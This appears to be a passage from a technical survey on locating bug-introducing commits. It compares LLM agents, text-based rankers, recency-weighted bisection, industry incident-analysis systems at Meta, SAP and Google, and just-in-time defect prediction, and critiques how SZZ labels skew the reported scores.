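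The older text-based methods, which work from a bug report, also do much better when a failing test has already ruled out most of the history. Bug2Commit put the right commit in its top five for 85 of the 130 bugs on the shortened list, but for only 25 on the whole history. FBL-BERT fell from 69 bugs to seven.

A current model would almost certainly do better, but the size of the improvement is unknown because the four teams that tested agents in 2026 all gave them the fix. Their results don't transfer directly, since nearly all of Simple-SZZ-Agent's search strings came from the lines the fix removed or from the fix's commit message, and neither exists yet. Claude Code's method of skimming commit titles and opening the promising ones would also work with a bug report, although a report describes what a user saw, often in words that no commit title contains.

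Suitable test data are also scarcer. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026), a study of database programs that became slower, notes that many public reports name only the commit that fixed the problem.

### Putting the ranking to work in bisection

A ranking that only decides which commits to test first can be useful without being right. In *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) show that recent commits are more likely to have introduced a bug, whereas ordinary bisection treats all commits as equally likely. They collected 8,172 bugs from the compiler GCC, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB, using a small language model to find the introducing commit in developers' discussions. A check of 100 records per project found no errors. On average across the three projects, half of the introducing commits were in the newest 0.69% of the history at the time of the report. In a history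 of 200,000 commits, that is about the last 1,400.

Their tool therefore picks each commit to test so that half of the past culprits, measured by their distance from the newest commit, lie on each side. For one GCC bug with 172,573 candidates, a single test reduced the range to 1,327 commits, where ordinary bisection would have left 86,286. The search took 10 tests instead of 18. Another GCC bug, introduced in 2013 but reported in 2020, took 21 tests instead of 17. The average over the three projects fell from 17.1 tests to 12.7.

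Every verdict in these simulated searches is right, so they don't test the problems that make syzbot fail. The skew towards recent commits may also be somewhat exaggerated, because developers can more easily identify a recent culprit and write its hash in the discussion.

An and colleagues used Fonte's scores in the same way and cut the average search from roughly ten tests to four. About half of that saving, or three tests, comes from dropping the 89% of commits that never touched the failing code. On the shortened list, the scores saved tests for 133 of the 206 bugs and added some for 17. This was also a simulation in which every test verdict was correct. A language model's ranking could replace Fonte's scores, and a bad ranking would add a few tests without changing which commit the search finds.

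*Time Travel* (2025) uses a language model to judge each version that git bisect checks. The model reads the differences between the current version and the one checked before it, rules out versions that would not compile, and then works through a series of questions before it answers good or bad. In principle, this allows bisection for a bug that nobody has a test for. But in a long history the model has to give about 18 correct answers in a row, and in the kernel tests, models that judged single commits flagged far too many as buggy. SZZ-Agent also used a model to guide a binary search, with the fix available to it, and did no worse when Risse and Böhme removed the binary search.

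An agent that both reads and runs code could check its own candidates by running a failing test just before and just after each commit to see whether the failure began there. Lyu and colleagues propose running code as a next step for AGENTSZZ, to separate commits that introduce a fault from those that only expose it. As in the Java audit, the original failing test can't make that distinction. For the function that averages a day's orders, the agent would have to write a new test that calls the function directly with an empty day, then run it on the older commits. None of the agents in the four 2026 comparisons worked this way.

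### What companies report

Large companies face this problem daily, often under time pressure. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that suggests which code changes may have caused an incident. Meta further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model even then, on internal wikis and code, and then on about 5,000 examples of root cause analysis. The root cause was among the model's top five suggestions in 42% of past investigations.

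Meta obtained this figure by backtesting, or replaying old incidents with only the information available when each investigation began. This is a sound method because it keeps hindsight out of the input. But a backtest can include only investigations that found a cause, and those may have been the easier ones. In the 58% of cases where the list missed the cause, an engineer who trusted it would have checked five harmless changes first. Outsiders also can't rerun the test or compare the result with a simple rule, such as suggesting the five newest changes to the affected service.

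ZenML, a software company, summarises a talk by a Meta engineer about a system of AI agents for incidents. The system's first hypothesis about the root cause was right 40% of the time, and the time from detection to mitigation fell by more than 60% across over 1,000 incidents. This 40% for a single guess may not be comparable with the earlier 42% for five, because a root cause need not be a commit, and a hypothesis that names the right service may count as correct without naming any change.

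Figures for time saved are even harder to interpret. Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a platform on which more than 300 teams run 50,000 automated analyses a day, and credits it with cutting the time to resolve incidents by 20% to 80%. The usage figures show that engineers find the platform worth using, but the time saved could be partly due to other improvements over the same period, and a range that wide gives little idea of the typical gain.

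An and colleagues, one of whom works at the German software company SAP, ran a more detailed test on failures there. Developers of SAP's HANA database merge many commits each day and test them together, so a failure could come from any commit in the batch. The researchers applied Fonte to 23 such failures from July and August 2022, with an average of 18.5 commits per batch, and took the correct answers from SAP's own automatic bisection. Fonte ranked the right commit first in 10 cases (43%) and in the top five in 20 (87%). Random order would have put it first in none and in the top five in one. With only 23 failures, the true top-one rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 63%. Each bisection step can take several hours at SAP, and the researchers expected Fonte's scores to cut the number of steps by 32%.

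Google avoids much of the search by testing each change separately. According to *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026), some integration tests, which check that several parts of a system work together, run when a developer sends a change to a reviewer. A failure appears as a comment that blocks the change until someone resolves it. The change under review is usually the obvious suspect, so the language model is used to explain the failure. This works only for faults that the tests catch, not latent ones.

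### Predicting bugs when the commit is made

In just-in-time defect prediction, a model estimates the chance that a new commit contains a bug, before anyone has seen a failure. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) compares three well-known predictors on commits from Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and OpenStack, software for running cloud services. DeepJIT is a neural network that takes in commit messages and features of the change. CodeBERT4JIT takes the same kinds of input but uses CodeBERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text and code. LApredict is a statistical formula that uses only the number of lines a commit adds.

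*KG-Commit* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a model that used only one measure of a change's size matched complex models. A pretrained model that can't beat such a simple one has probably learned little about bugs from the code itself.

How researchers split commits into training and test data strongly affects such comparisons. If they split them at random, the model trains on some commits made after the ones it has to judge and can learn which files later had problems. *Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (2025) avoids this by training on the oldest part of a project's history and testing on the next 10%, then repeating the procedure with a longer history, for five rounds in total. The results should be closer to what a developer would see. This setup also requires the model to handle change, since *KG-Commit* also cites work showing that the traits of bug-introducing changes shift over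 time.

Sorting commits by date isn't enough to make a test strictly fair, because a commit counts as clean until someone fixes a bug in it. The GCC commit from 2013 would have counted as clean for seven years. The test would also have to hide every label that depends on a fix made after the training period.

The labels also distort the scores, because many of these datasets take them from SZZ. If SZZ had the 58% recall and 42% precision it had in the kernel study, a predictor that flagged exactly the commits that introduced bugs would have an F1 of only 0.49. Its measured precision would be 0.58, because SZZ would have labelled only 58% of the commits it flagged. Its measured recall would be 0.42, because only 42% of the labelled commits would actually have introduced bugs. A model that had learned SZZ's mistakes could score higher than this perfect predictor.

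A perfect model's recall is probably limited to about the same low level on other projects, because it could not be much higher than plain SZZ's precision. In the tests by Risse and Böhme, that precision was 0.49 on the kernel fixes and 0.41 to 0.48 on the GitHub and Apache fixes.

SZZ's errors also favour predictions based on line count. The more lines a commit adds, the more likely a later fix is to change one of them, and SZZ then blames the commit whether or not it caused the bug. LApredict's good results may therefore come partly from predicting which commits SZZ will blame. Testing it on labels written by developers would show how much of its accuracy remains.

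Production incidents are another kind of label. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes Diff Risk Score, a Llama model fine-tuned to estimate how likely a code change is to cause a production incident. Meta used to block nearly all changes during sensitive periods. It now uses the score to decide which ones can go out, and reports minimal impact on customers and the business.

Such a score can work well for that purpose and still be nearly useless for identifying the commit that caused a failure. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an incident, and the model flags the riskiest 5% of changes, which include half of the harmful ones. Holding back that 5% would prevent half of the incidents, but 99 of every 100 flagged changes would be harmless. The score is more useful for finding the culprit once a failure has narrowed the set of candidate commits. Orca used such a prediction to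 break ties between commits that matched a symptom equally well.
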